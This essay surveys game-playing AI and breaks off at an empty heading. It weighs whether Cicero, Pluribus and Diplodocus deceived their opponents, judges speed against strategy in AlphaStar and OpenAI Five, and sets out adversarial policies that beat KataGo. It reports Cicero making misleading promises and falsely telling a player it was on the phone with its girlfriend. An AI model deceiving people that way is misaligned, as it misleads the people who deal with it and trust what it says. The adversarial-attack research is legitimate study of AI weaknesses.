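| Poker bluff | Doubtful | Only if opponents underestimate how often the program bluffs | Yes, if the opponent folds a better hand |
| Diplodocus's feint | Unknown | Not shown by one game | Unknown, but testable |
| Cicero's excuse | Probably not | Yes | Probably not, unless the value filter selected it |

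Whether a poker bluff counts as deception depends on the definition. In the one-bet poker game, a third of pot-sized bets are bluffs. An opponent who knows this and folds a better hand is uncertain about the cards but has no false belief about the odds. Park and colleagues count Pluribus's bluffs as deception because a large bet typically indicates a strong hand, but an opponent who knows how often Pluribus bluffs would not assume that its hand is strong. The formal definition is easier to meet because beliefs are inferred from actions. By folding, the opponent acts as if the bettor's hand were strong, and the program bets its weak hand only because the opponent may fold. The intention-based account requires an aim to create a false belief, but the poker programs only calculated which bets earned the most.

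Whether the feint was deceptive depends on what Diplodocus would have done in other circumstances. A researcher could rerun the position with an Austria that was certain to lower its defences. If Diplodocus then stopped sending friendly signals, that would be evidence that it had used them to get Austria to lower its defences. The researcher would also need to check whether the program already predicted its own attack when it sent the signals. The functional definition requires that the signals mislead people regularly, and Zijlstra describes only one game.

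Cicero's excuse is the clearest falsehood of the three, since the program recalculated its plan whenever a message arrived. It fits the functional definition well because it recurred, misled people and helped Cicero. But nothing in the published design recorded why Cicero had been silent, so the program had no stored truth to contradict. The language model would probably have written the same apology even if the recipient's cooperation had been guaranteed, because people write such apologies after a silence. If so, the excuse fails the formal test of intention. It could pass if the value filter had removed more candid messages and left the excuse.

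### Was Cicero "largely honest"?

The Cicero paper says the team achieved its results by making the program "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta also presents honesty as one of Cicero's tactics. According to Zijlstra, honesty is strategic because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar again, so lies work only if they are rare.

Park and colleagues reply that Cicero "turned out to be an expert liar". They found several examples in the published game records. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend the North Sea against any invader. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the promise after agreeing to the attack. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the charge.

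The example shows that Cicero made a seriously misleading promise, but it is weaker evidence of premeditation. Cicero planned only its orders for the current turn. For later turns, the plan it gave the language model came from a model that imitated people. The language model was also given Cicero's conversations with all six other players and had been trained on games full of double-dealing. It could therefore have written what a human playing France would say to England after a deal with Germany, without any plan to set up a false alliance.

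The two sides also mean different things by honesty. Meta designed Cicero to base each message on its plan at that moment. Park and colleagues add that an honest player must keep its promises, and little in Cicero's design made it do so. Cicero updated its plan after every message and gave only a small bonus to orders that fitted the conversation. If people were 100 times as likely to keep an agreement as to break it after a given conversation, the bonus for keeping it would be 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. Cicero would therefore break the agreement for an expected gain of more than 1.4 percentage points of score.

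Some of Cicero's messages must have been false even by Meta's standard. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan in 126 test situations. In a separate test, the consistency check caught 65% of contradictory messages and wrongly removed 24% of the others. These figures suggest that about 3% of the messages Cicero sent contradicted its plan, or roughly four in a typical game of 130 messages. Many may have been mistakes rather than useful lies, and the estimate is rough because the team chose test situations it found interesting. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a value model from Cicero to flag proposals likely to be deceptive, and a similar method might give a better count.

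A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the Diplomacy AI* objects that Cicero's betrayals are too far removed from real life to count as deception, and compares them to a computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization breaking a peace treaty on a die roll. The objection is reasonable for broken alliances, which every Diplomacy player expects, though it doesn't settle whether the designers intended them. It applies less well to what Cicero said about itself, because the other players did not know it was a program. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

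## Beating people in real-time games: strategy or speed

In a real-time game everyone acts continuously, so speed can be an advantage, unlike in Diplomacy, where players have minutes to write each set of orders and gain nothing by writing them faster. A program can win a real-time game by making better decisions, such as what to build and when to attack, or by carrying out ordinary decisions faster and more precisely than people can. StarCraft players call the first skill *macro* (managing the economy and the overall plan) and the second *micro* (controlling individual units in a fight).

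### How AlphaStar's league worked

A StarCraft II player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, soldiers and more workers. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player commands one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and sees only what their own units can see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step.

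With so many actions, trial and error alone rarely finds a new strategy. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it has not learned to use them, and it must get thousands of steps right before the change helps. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 human games, and a penalty for deviating from the imitation policy kept it close to human play during later training. In a shortened training run without human data, the agent's test rating was 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. With human data, it reached 1,540. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's unusual strategies, AlphaStar's therefore developed from human play.

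As in rock-paper-scissors, self-play in StarCraft can go round in circles, with agents forgetting how to beat older strategies. DeepMind's solution was a league, a growing collection of saved agents. Three kinds of agent train in it:

- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against current main agents, half against saved agents from the whole league, and the rest mostly against opponents that they have forgotten how to beat.
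- Main exploiters play only against main agents, current or saved, and look for weaknesses in them.
- League exploiters play against saved agents from the whole league and look for strategies that none of them can beat.

A main exploiter's strategy only has to work against the league's main agents. Once the exploiter beats all three of them in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy of it. The exploiter then returns to the imitation policy and starts looking for another weakness, while the main agents learn to beat the saved copy. DeepMind's October 2019 article *AlphaStar* compares the exploiters to a practice partner who exposes a friend's flaws instead of trying to beat every possible opponent.

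The league also makes each main agent practise most against the opponents that trouble it. The probability of meeting a saved opponent $B$ is proportional to

$$(1 - w_B)^p$$

where $w_B$ is the agent's win rate against $B$, and $p$ sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose that $p$ is 2 and that the agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays 71% of these games against the hardest opponent and only 1% against the easiest. A rare but effective counter-strategy gets far more attention this way than it would if all opponents were equally likely.

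In shortened tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 players. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* analysed 888 of them and found that many specialised exploiters formed a separate cluster and that main agents were generally stronger than league exploiters.

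The exploiters played only against other programs, and the agents that DeepMind later entered on the public ladder were main agents. DeepMind used the league to find and remove weaknesses in AlphaStar rather than to find weaknesses in human players.

### Ten wins and a defeat

An early version of AlphaStar won 5–0 against each of two professionals in December 2018, first Dario Wünsch (TLO) and then, after another week of training, Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January article announcing the results, ranks MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. Every game was Protoss against Protoss, although TLO specialises in Zerg. DeepMind also drew a different agent from the league for each game, so neither player could use what he had learned about one agent in the next game.

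Some of the strategies were unfamiliar. Early in training, agents in the league favoured quick, risky attacks. Later agents dropped these and tried other strategies, such as building more workers than a base would normally have, or sacrificing two Oracles (a type of aircraft) to disrupt the opponent's workers. Building extra workers does not require fast control. TLO said that AlphaStar had shown him "strategies I hadn't thought of before". MaNa, by contrast, was surprised by how human its style of play was.

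AlphaStar's use of Stalkers is harder to judge. Stalkers shoot from a distance and can teleport a short way, but they normally lose to Immortals, which are much tougher. In one game AlphaStar used a large group of Stalkers to beat an army that included Immortals, partly by pulling damaged Stalkers out of danger.

The same army can be a bad choice for a slow player and a good one for a fast player. Suppose ten units with 100 health each face an enemy that does 100 damage a second, always to one unit at a time. If their player leaves them in place, five are dead after five seconds. If the player withdraws each unit when it has 10 health left, all ten are still alive, but this takes one well-timed command every 0.9 seconds. AlphaStar's choice of Stalkers was a strategic decision, but it may have been a good one only because of how well AlphaStar controlled them.

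The January broadcast showed all ten of AlphaStar's wins as recordings, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* complained. MaNa then played one more game live and won. He harassed AlphaStar by repeatedly flying a small force into its base in a transport. Each time, AlphaStar turned its main army back to defend, and the transport left before the army could catch it. While the army went back and forth, MaNa built up the force that won him the game.

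AlphaStar lost this game through poor decisions. It sent its whole army back to defend when a few units would have been enough, leaving the rest free to attack, and its fast control could not make up for this. But the agent was a prototype that had trained for only seven days and, unlike the earlier agents, had to move a camera around the map as people do. One game is not enough to tell whether a fully trained agent would have made the same mistake.

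### The dispute over action rates

DeepMind concluded in January that AlphaStar had won because of better decisions, not faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the map. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Its average delay between seeing something and acting on it was 350 milliseconds.

Average speed is a poor measure in StarCraft, because short fights often decide the game. For example, an agent that performs 165 actions in 55 seconds and 115 in the next five averages 280 a minute. If the decisive fight takes place in those last five seconds, the agent is acting at a rate of 1,380 a minute during it. Human averages also include many actions that have no effect on the game.

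Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's rapid-fire keys had inflated his average and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. This makes the comparison of averages much less useful, though DeepMind did not change its conclusion.

AlphaStar also had the advantage of receiving information about every visible unit at once, while TLO and MaNa had to move a camera and could inspect only one area at a time. DeepMind countered that AlphaStar switched between areas about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did, and that a version with a camera became almost as strong in internal games. Vinyals and colleagues later found that the camera was a clearer handicap for agents trained only by imitation, which beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent 96% of the time without a camera and 87% with one.

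Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different action limits. Halving the standard limit barely changed the test rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, while cutting it to a quarter lowered the rating to 1,419. Removing the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,392. They suggest that agents without a limit may have spent more of their training perfecting fights and less exploring strategies. This is good evidence that AlphaStar's training did not need extreme speed to produce a strong agent. But the test opponents were programs, so the experiment cannot show how much extra speed would have helped against people.

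For the later version, DeepMind agreed on stricter limits with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could perform at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, including camera movements, which restricted its bursts as well as its average speed. In the public games, AlphaStar averaged 183 to 211 effective actions a minute, depending on its race, while people averaged 165 to 205, but its fastest bursts were well below theirs.

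Unlike a human player, AlphaStar could still select any group of units anywhere on the map, and it could aim at places outside the camera view more accurately than people can. TLO said that its control was excellent but did not feel superhuman, and that the games felt fair. He could compare the two versions because he had lost to the first, but he had also advised DeepMind on the limits and was an author of the paper.

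### AlphaStar on the public ladder

In 2019 the restricted version of AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know which games were against AlphaStar.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
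| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest league on the service, but they were not superhuman. The comparison covered about 90,000 players on the European server, so roughly 60 of them were rated above the Protoss agent and more than 200 above the Zerg agent. Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, higher than the ratings of all three agents.

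The stricter limits may explain part of the difference between these results and the 5–0 victories, but other conditions changed too. The early agents played one race on one map, while the later ones faced opponents of all three races on four maps. TLO was also no longer playing his second-best race when he earned his rating. These results don't show how much speed contributed to the early wins.

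The ladder games also gave people little opportunity to look for weaknesses. DeepMind stopped an earlier test when AlphaStar's anonymity broke down after 50 games, and it spread the final games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to identify. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation if people played it repeatedly. MaNa said in October 2019 that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

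AlphaStar remained unusual under the new limits. Diego Schwimer, a professional who competes as Kelazhur and advised DeepMind, called its play "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how much of the game professionals had really explored. His comment appeared in DeepMind's own article and doesn't describe a particular strategy, but it suggests that AlphaStar's strange style did not depend entirely on superhuman bursts of speed.

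### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a real-time game for two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five controls its heroes with five copies of the same neural network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none on 13 April 2019.

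The two teams played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of its 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units. OpenAI Five bought items according to hand-written rules. OpenAI trained the rest of its behavior through self-play, with extra rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources.

OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, and never much more slowly. Typical human visual reactions take about 250 milliseconds in laboratory tests, but Berner and colleagues concede that people probably react more slowly during a Dota game. OpenAI Five received all the information available to its team at every step, while a person has to click on different parts of the map to see it. Because its five copies share one policy and see nearly the same information, they can coordinate without talking. Berner and colleagues do not think the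 differences in what the program and people could see significantly biased the comparison.

OpenAI Five moved heroes around the map much more often than people do, and it readily used up items and powerful abilities that people save for a better opportunity. It also attacked with badly injured heroes when people would have retreated. These attacks may have depended on its reaction speed, like AlphaStar's use of Stalkers, but people could easily copy the other two habits.

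Against OG, OpenAI Five also bought dead heroes back into the game unusually early, according to Player.One. Human teams usually save their money for later. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, attributed the early buybacks to a preference for short-term gains. The training settings partly support this explanation. By the end of training, OpenAI Five weighed rewards over a horizon of about 14 minutes, which is long for a program of this kind but much shorter than a typical 45-minute game. Its designers also think the extra rewards probably influenced its style.

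Hero selection shows some of OpenAI Five's decisions before speed matters. OpenAI reports that in a test in August 2018, after the teams had chosen their heroes, OpenAI Five predicted a 95% chance of winning, although human observers thought the match-up was about even, and it won. The audience then chose a deliberately poor set of heroes for it, and it predicted a 2.9% chance and lost. Two games are too few to show that its predictions were accurate, and the predictions were based on games against itself, in which both sides used the heroes as it did.

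### How a few teams beat it

OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days after the match with OG. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Its 7,215 wins included 3,140 games that the other team abandoned, some before play began. Excluding those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams won the remaining 42 games. GamesBeat reports that only four teams won twice in a row, and that one of them won ten in a row. Luck is unlikely to explain that streak, because even a team as strong as OpenAI Five, which would win half its games, would win ten particular games in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

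The winning team avoided large fights. According to ONE Esports, its players spread out to attack along different lanes (the three main paths between the bases) and stopped creeps (small computer-controlled soldiers) from reaching the team's base. The program had shown a similar weakness early in training, when it relied on large group fights and fell far behind if the other team avoided them. All five of its recorded losses in the summer of 2018 lasted more than 35 minutes, while its seven wins took less than 32.

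Berner and colleagues report that the final version had become better at gathering resources when it was behind. The ten-game streak suggests that the old weakness had not completely disappeared, though one team's results are limited evidence. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had also switched off the program's learning for the public games, so it could not adapt once a team found a method that worked.

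The day after the OG match, Irpan (2019) predicted that somebody would find a "cheese strategy", a trick the program could not handle. The prediction was partly right, as one team found a repeatable method, but few others won even twice. The players who beat the program had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, and most of them held the game's highest rank, so the method may have required considerable skill.

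MaNa and the ten-game winners both avoided the kind of fight in which the programs were strongest. They made the programs decide where to send their units, a decision in which precise control was less useful.

### The Generals.io agent

The rules of Generals.io remove one form of speed advantage, the ability to act more often than an opponent. Two players expand their territory across a grid, and each tries to capture the other's base, called the general, while most of the enemy's land is hidden. Each turn lasts half a second and allows one move per player, and the game carries out both moves at the same time.

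Straka and colleagues trained their agent only on wins and losses, without a league or human games. It always played against a current copy of itself. Training took a week on four graphics processors. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, so this does not show that AlphaStar could have succeeded without its league.

The agent had a 189–67 record against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, and a 32–18 record against shimatetsu. If the agent and its opponents had been equally strong, the chance of it doing at least this well would have been less than one in 10<sup>14</sup> against Mithraaaa and about 3% against shimatetsu.

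The record against Mithraaaa is especially useful because a strong player had 256 games to look for the agent's weaknesses. The agent won almost three quarters of them, even though its settings stayed the same throughout. Straka and colleagues have released the recordings, so others can check whether Mithraaaa's results improved with practice.

The agent still has advantages under the one-move rule. Half a second is very little time for a person to read the board and choose a move. The agent also receives a record of the opponent's total army and land over the previous 512 turns, or about four minutes, while a person has to watch those totals and remember how they changed.

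One part of the agent's network seems to track where the hidden general might be. After the two sides met, but before the general was visible, the area this part weighted most heavily contained the general on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Straka and colleagues caution that this does not prove the agent used the information to choose its moves. If it did, some of its advantage came from working out hidden information quickly, which is different from fast clicking and may not be a new strategy.

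Straka and colleagues measured the agent's strength and studied its training but reported no expert reactions to its play, so it is unknown whether its style surprised anyone.

### What a fair test would equalise

The four versions faced very different restrictions:

| Agent | Actions | Reaction delay | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 2018 | Average of 277 a minute, with fast bursts | 350 ms on average | All visible units at once |
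| AlphaStar, 2019 | At most 22 in five seconds | 110 ms, plus an average wait of 370 ms between observations | Camera |
| OpenAI Five | Up to 7.5 a second for each hero | 217 ms on average | All the team's information at once |
| Generals.io agent | One move per half-second turn, as for people | Must answer within the turn | Same hidden areas as for people |

A fair test of strategy would limit the program's rate of useful actions over a few seconds, since a limit on the average allows superhuman bursts. It would also hold the program to human reaction times, human accuracy and the amount of the map that a person can inspect at once. People would also need time to study the program. The professionals who played Libratus had almost three weeks and a daily record of its cards, while AlphaStar's ladder opponents did not know when they were playing it.

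A program and a person cannot compete on exactly equal terms, partly because people differ so much. Vinyals and colleagues write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for such matches. A speed limit based on the fastest professional would be generous to the program in most games. Even a limit based on an average professional would let the program perform at that level every second, without getting tired or distracted.

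Slowing StarCraft down would reduce the advantage of speed, but it would also change the game. Its designers built it around the limits of human attention and reactions, and some strategies work by overloading the opponent. After losing to AlphaStar, MaNa said he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting "human reactions". A slower game would make that skill less valuable for human players as well.

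A real-time game meant to test strategy should equalise how players carry out their decisions, but it does not have to equalise their thinking. Go matches do not limit a program to the number of positions a person can examine, because finding good moves is the skill they are meant to test. In real-time games, however, thinking and acting are hard to separate when a person has half a second to do both.

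Researchers could therefore test individual strategies instead of trying to make a whole match fair. They could have the same agent play people under several action limits and see which strategies it still wins with. Professionals could also try the strategies themselves. If building extra workers helps them win more often, the benefit does not depend on AlphaStar's speed. Sending massed Stalkers against Immortals would probably work much less well for them.

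## How people beat superhuman Go programs

Speed hardly matters in Go because players have hours for a game, so a person who beats a superhuman Go program has usually found a flaw in its judgement. Lee Sedol did this once, in the fourth game of his 2016 match against AlphaGo. A few years later, people learned to do it repeatedly against KataGo and several other programs, using a strategy that another program had discovered.

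### Lee Sedol's move 78

AlphaGo had already won the match when the fourth game began on 13 March, and it held a strong position for the first half of that game, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). On move 78, Lee Sedol, playing White, placed a wedge (a stone between two black stones) near the centre of the board. It threatened to break up the area AlphaGo had been building there. AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, and Lee won by resignation after 180 moves.

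Before detecting the problem, AlphaGo chose at least four moves using a value estimate that was far too high. The estimate was around 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87", according to tweets by Demis Hassabis quoted in WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016).

The professional Michael Redmond called the wedge brilliant on the day of the game. Garlock (2016) reports that after reviewing the game with members of the DeepMind team, he was convinced the move "didn't actually work". If he was right, a correct reply would have defeated the wedge, and Lee won because he had led AlphaGo into a position that it misjudged.

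Uberdude, a Go forum contributor, points out in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that AlphaGo had rated the wedge about as unlikely as its own move 37, so its search had probably spent little time on the wedge before Lee played it. The low rating explains why AlphaGo was unprepared, but not why it answered badly, because once the stone was on the board, every simulation started from the new position and the wedge's low probability no longer mattered. AlphaGo still had to find the right reply and judge the fight that followed.

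The team called such errors "delusions", meaning gaps in the program's knowledge that persisted over many moves. David Silver said he predicted a 4–1 result before the match because AlphaGo suffered a delusion in about one game in five. At that rate, the chance of at least one delusion in a five-game match was 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. The designers therefore anticipated this kind of failure but did not know which position would cause it. Aja Huang, also on the team, said in June 2016 that they had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo would now keep its advantage after move 78.

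Silver describes the repair more generally in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, published in Communications of the ACM. The team collected 100 positions that had caused delusions, and the later program AlphaZero judged every one correctly without special training on them. He concludes that self-play corrects its own errors if it runs for long enough. The result is good evidence that more training fixed the known errors, but the test could not reveal errors that nobody had found.

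After winning the fourth game, Lee said he had found weaknesses in the program (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*). But he had no repeatable method. He drew on that game when he chose his opening for the fifth, and lost. When AlphaGo let a group of its own stones die in the fifth game, it looked like another blunder. But Fan, Gu and Zhou report in *Game 5* that the program's estimate had barely changed, unlike in the fourth game, and that AlphaGo, playing White, was still not behind.

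### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Hassabis said after Lee's win that it is hard to find weaknesses "from internal evaluations alone", according to beSUCCESS. That was part of the reason DeepMind had AlphaGo play a human champion. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and nine colleagues instead trained a program to find KataGo's weaknesses.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* calls the trained opponent the adversary and KataGo the victim. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could also query KataGo's network for its evaluation of any position, which anyone with a copy of the program can do, but it could not read the network's weights. KataGo's network stayed fixed throughout, so it did not learn from its losses.

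In self-play, a program learns from both sides' moves. Wang's team trained their adversary only on its own moves, because they wanted it to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. During search, an ordinary Go program uses its own policy to predict its opponent's replies, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary used KataGo's policy instead.

Suppose a move sets a crude trap that wins if the opponent ignores it and loses if the opponent answers it. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), a search that assumes the opponent will answer values the move at about −1. If KataGo's policy ignores the trap 95% of the time, the adversary's search values the move at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The adversary can therefore learn moves that would be terrible against a competent opponent.

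This prediction is exact only when KataGo plays without search. The team also built a version that runs KataGo's full search for each predicted reply, but the compute it needs grows in proportion to KataGo's visits. They trained the adversary with the version that needs less compute, which was good enough even against KataGo with search.

The adversary started with a small network and random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full KataGo program, so the team first trained it against early, weak versions. They moved to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough. For the later attack, they then increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits a move.

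The team estimated that KataGo's strongest network at the time played like a weak professional without search, became superhuman at around 128 visits, and was more than 600 Elo points above the top human player at 512 visits. These figures come from a chain of matches between programs, but the main results involve far more search, so small errors in the estimates don't matter.

### Passing too early

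The first successful adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. The game finishes when the players pass one after the other. Human players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting the score. Under the computer rules used in these games, most dead stones stay on the board, and an empty area counts for a player only if it borders none of the opponent's stones.

The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over much of the rest of the board. A human player would have considered those stones dead and the areas around them KataGo's. KataGo passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The adversary scored its whole corner, while its scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring much of the area around them.

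This adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times and won the three games in which it did not pass. After placing its last stone, KataGo typically predicted a win by about 135 points, although it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

KataGo misjudged the game it was playing, even though it had trained under these scoring rules, received them as an input and had its optional human-style features switched off. Go players might object, with some justification, that this is a trick with the rules and that KataGo had really won, since the same position would be a win for KataGo under human scoring. The trick no longer worked when KataGo searched with 32 visits or more.

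The team then patched KataGo to forbid passing while it had a legal move outside completely safe territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, which was otherwise about as strong as the original. The patch also introduced a small weakness. In some positions, neither player can move in a shared area without losing stones there, and the right choice is to pass. The patched program sometimes had to play the losing move.

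Wang's team trained a new adversary against the patched program. It learned a different attack, which also beat the original KataGo and did not depend on the scoring rules.

### Liberties and ring-shaped groups

A stone's *liberties* are the empty points next to it along the lines of the board. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

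A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*. The opponent cannot fill both at once, so the group always has a liberty left. When two opposing groups have surrounded each other and neither has two eyes, the one that runs out of liberties first usually dies. Players therefore need to know how many liberties each group has and whether its eyes are real.

Most groups of stones branch out without reconnecting, but occasionally a group links back to itself and forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones. The ring can still be captured if the opponent surrounds it from outside and the stones inside survive long enough for it to run out of liberties.

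The new adversary sets up this situation deliberately. It builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the adversary captures it. Because the ring is large, its loss usually decides the game.

In a typical game that the team analysed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move. The adversary played so poorly in the opening that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. On move 20 the adversary began a small group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it kept close to the edge and left the centre to KataGo.

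At move 74 the adversary began using the apparently dead stones. KataGo's stones around them had linked up into a ring, and over more than 100 moves the adversary slowly surrounded that ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move. The team's Go expert thought even a player with only a few months' experience might have found one. After move 189 the ring could not escape, and KataGo had no realistic chance of recovering.

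In most games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before its position collapsed, often until one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates changed much more gradually. AlphaGo's 70% estimate at move 79 was a similar error, but KataGo's estimates were higher, and the adversary could reproduce the error in almost any game.

The adversary took a long time to learn this attack. Around 40% of the way through training, it was already beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It did this by capturing large groups that had few liberties, but most of them were not rings. It later relied on rings, and only near the end of training did it consistently beat versions that used more search. One early, weak version of KataGo became harder for it to beat. That version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of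 them happened to save the group.

### How often the cyclic attack worked

The adversary used only 600 visits a move in its games against the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is less precise than the others because it comes from only 50 games, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%. The result is still remarkable, since a search of 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

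The games are usually lopsided. In the sample games on the *Cyclic attack* page of FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, the adversary often wins by more than 100 points. When the attack fails, the adversary can lose by more than 200 because it has given away most of the board.

More search reduced KataGo's weakness but did not eliminate it. A search can correct a wrong value estimate if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. Simulations that stop earlier end in positions where the network still evaluates the ring as safe. KataGo was tested on ten positions where it had missed its last chance to win while using 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

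The adversary adapted to stronger opponents by setting deeper traps. KataGo's decisive mistake came about six moves before the capture on average when it used little search, and about eight moves before when it used 10 million visits. The number of possible continuations grows quickly with each move, so even two more moves make a trap much harder to find. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits a move, and it chose a losing move every time.

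The adversary's failures show that it had learned a narrow skill. In all ten defeats that the team examined, it had built a ring or something very close to one. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but didn't, in some cases because it wrongly predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended. In the other six, KataGo broke out, though often with ordinary moves that it might have played without recognising the danger.

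Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Some readers objected that using this much computing power made the attack less impressive. They have a point, since most Go players could not have afforded the computing power needed to find the weakness. But once it was found, anyone could study the adversary's games and try the same strategy without a computer.

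### A champion's conqueror that loses to beginners

Wang, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the pass adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. The team put the cyclic adversary on the online Go server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and received a rank of about 17 kyu, roughly a beginner's level.

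These games show that the adversary had not simply become a better Go player than KataGo. They are also a clear example of *non-transitivity*, which Elo ratings can't represent: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and a novice who would have no chance against those professionals beats the adversary.

The comparison's one flaw is that the adversary predicted its human opponents' moves as though it were playing KataGo, so it often expected the wrong replies. The team doubts that better predictions would have made much difference, because the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo. Its opening moves were also poor.

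Other researchers had already trained an opponent that beat a weaker program, a copy of AlphaZero, in 65% of games when AlphaZero used 800 visits. Wang's team estimated that this AlphaZero was between the level of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman. Their own result is stronger because KataGo was well above human level in their tests and because people could learn the attack.

### Kellin Pelrine's games

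Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without help from a computer. Playing under normal conditions on KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

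Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and then nine stones, and won each time. In a nine-stone game, the program starts with nine stones on the board before Pelrine places any. A top professional with that advantage would beat practically any human or machine.

A person has to play the attack somewhat differently from the adversary. Pelrine first set up an inner group and made it advantageous for the program to surround it. In a game against KataGo with 100,000 visits a move, he had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill a gap in its ring around the group. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. He also had to keep enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game.

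KataGo's confidence made the attack easier. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about it, observes that the program keeps playing elsewhere instead of defending its ring of stones, often with slack moves like those AlphaGo made when it was ahead. The human player can ignore many of these moves and use the free turns to continue surrounding the ring.

Pelrine understood the adversary's idea well enough to use it in new positions and against new opponents, which shows that the adversary had found more than a few exact sequences of moves. Other players have since done the same as Pelrine. The attack is therefore also an unanticipated strategy that people learned from a program, although that program was a very poor player.

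Nobody seems to have used the weakness before, even though professionals and amateurs had been studying with KataGo since 2019. Wang's team did not know about it until their adversary program had learned to exploit it. Go programmers already knew of other weaknesses, such as programs' tendency to misjudge ladders and to go wrong in one very complicated opening sequence. KataGo's developer had dealt with these by adding a ladder calculator and extra training positions. The cyclic attack was more serious because it required no fixed sequence of moves and won consistently against a program using a great deal of search.

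### Other programs

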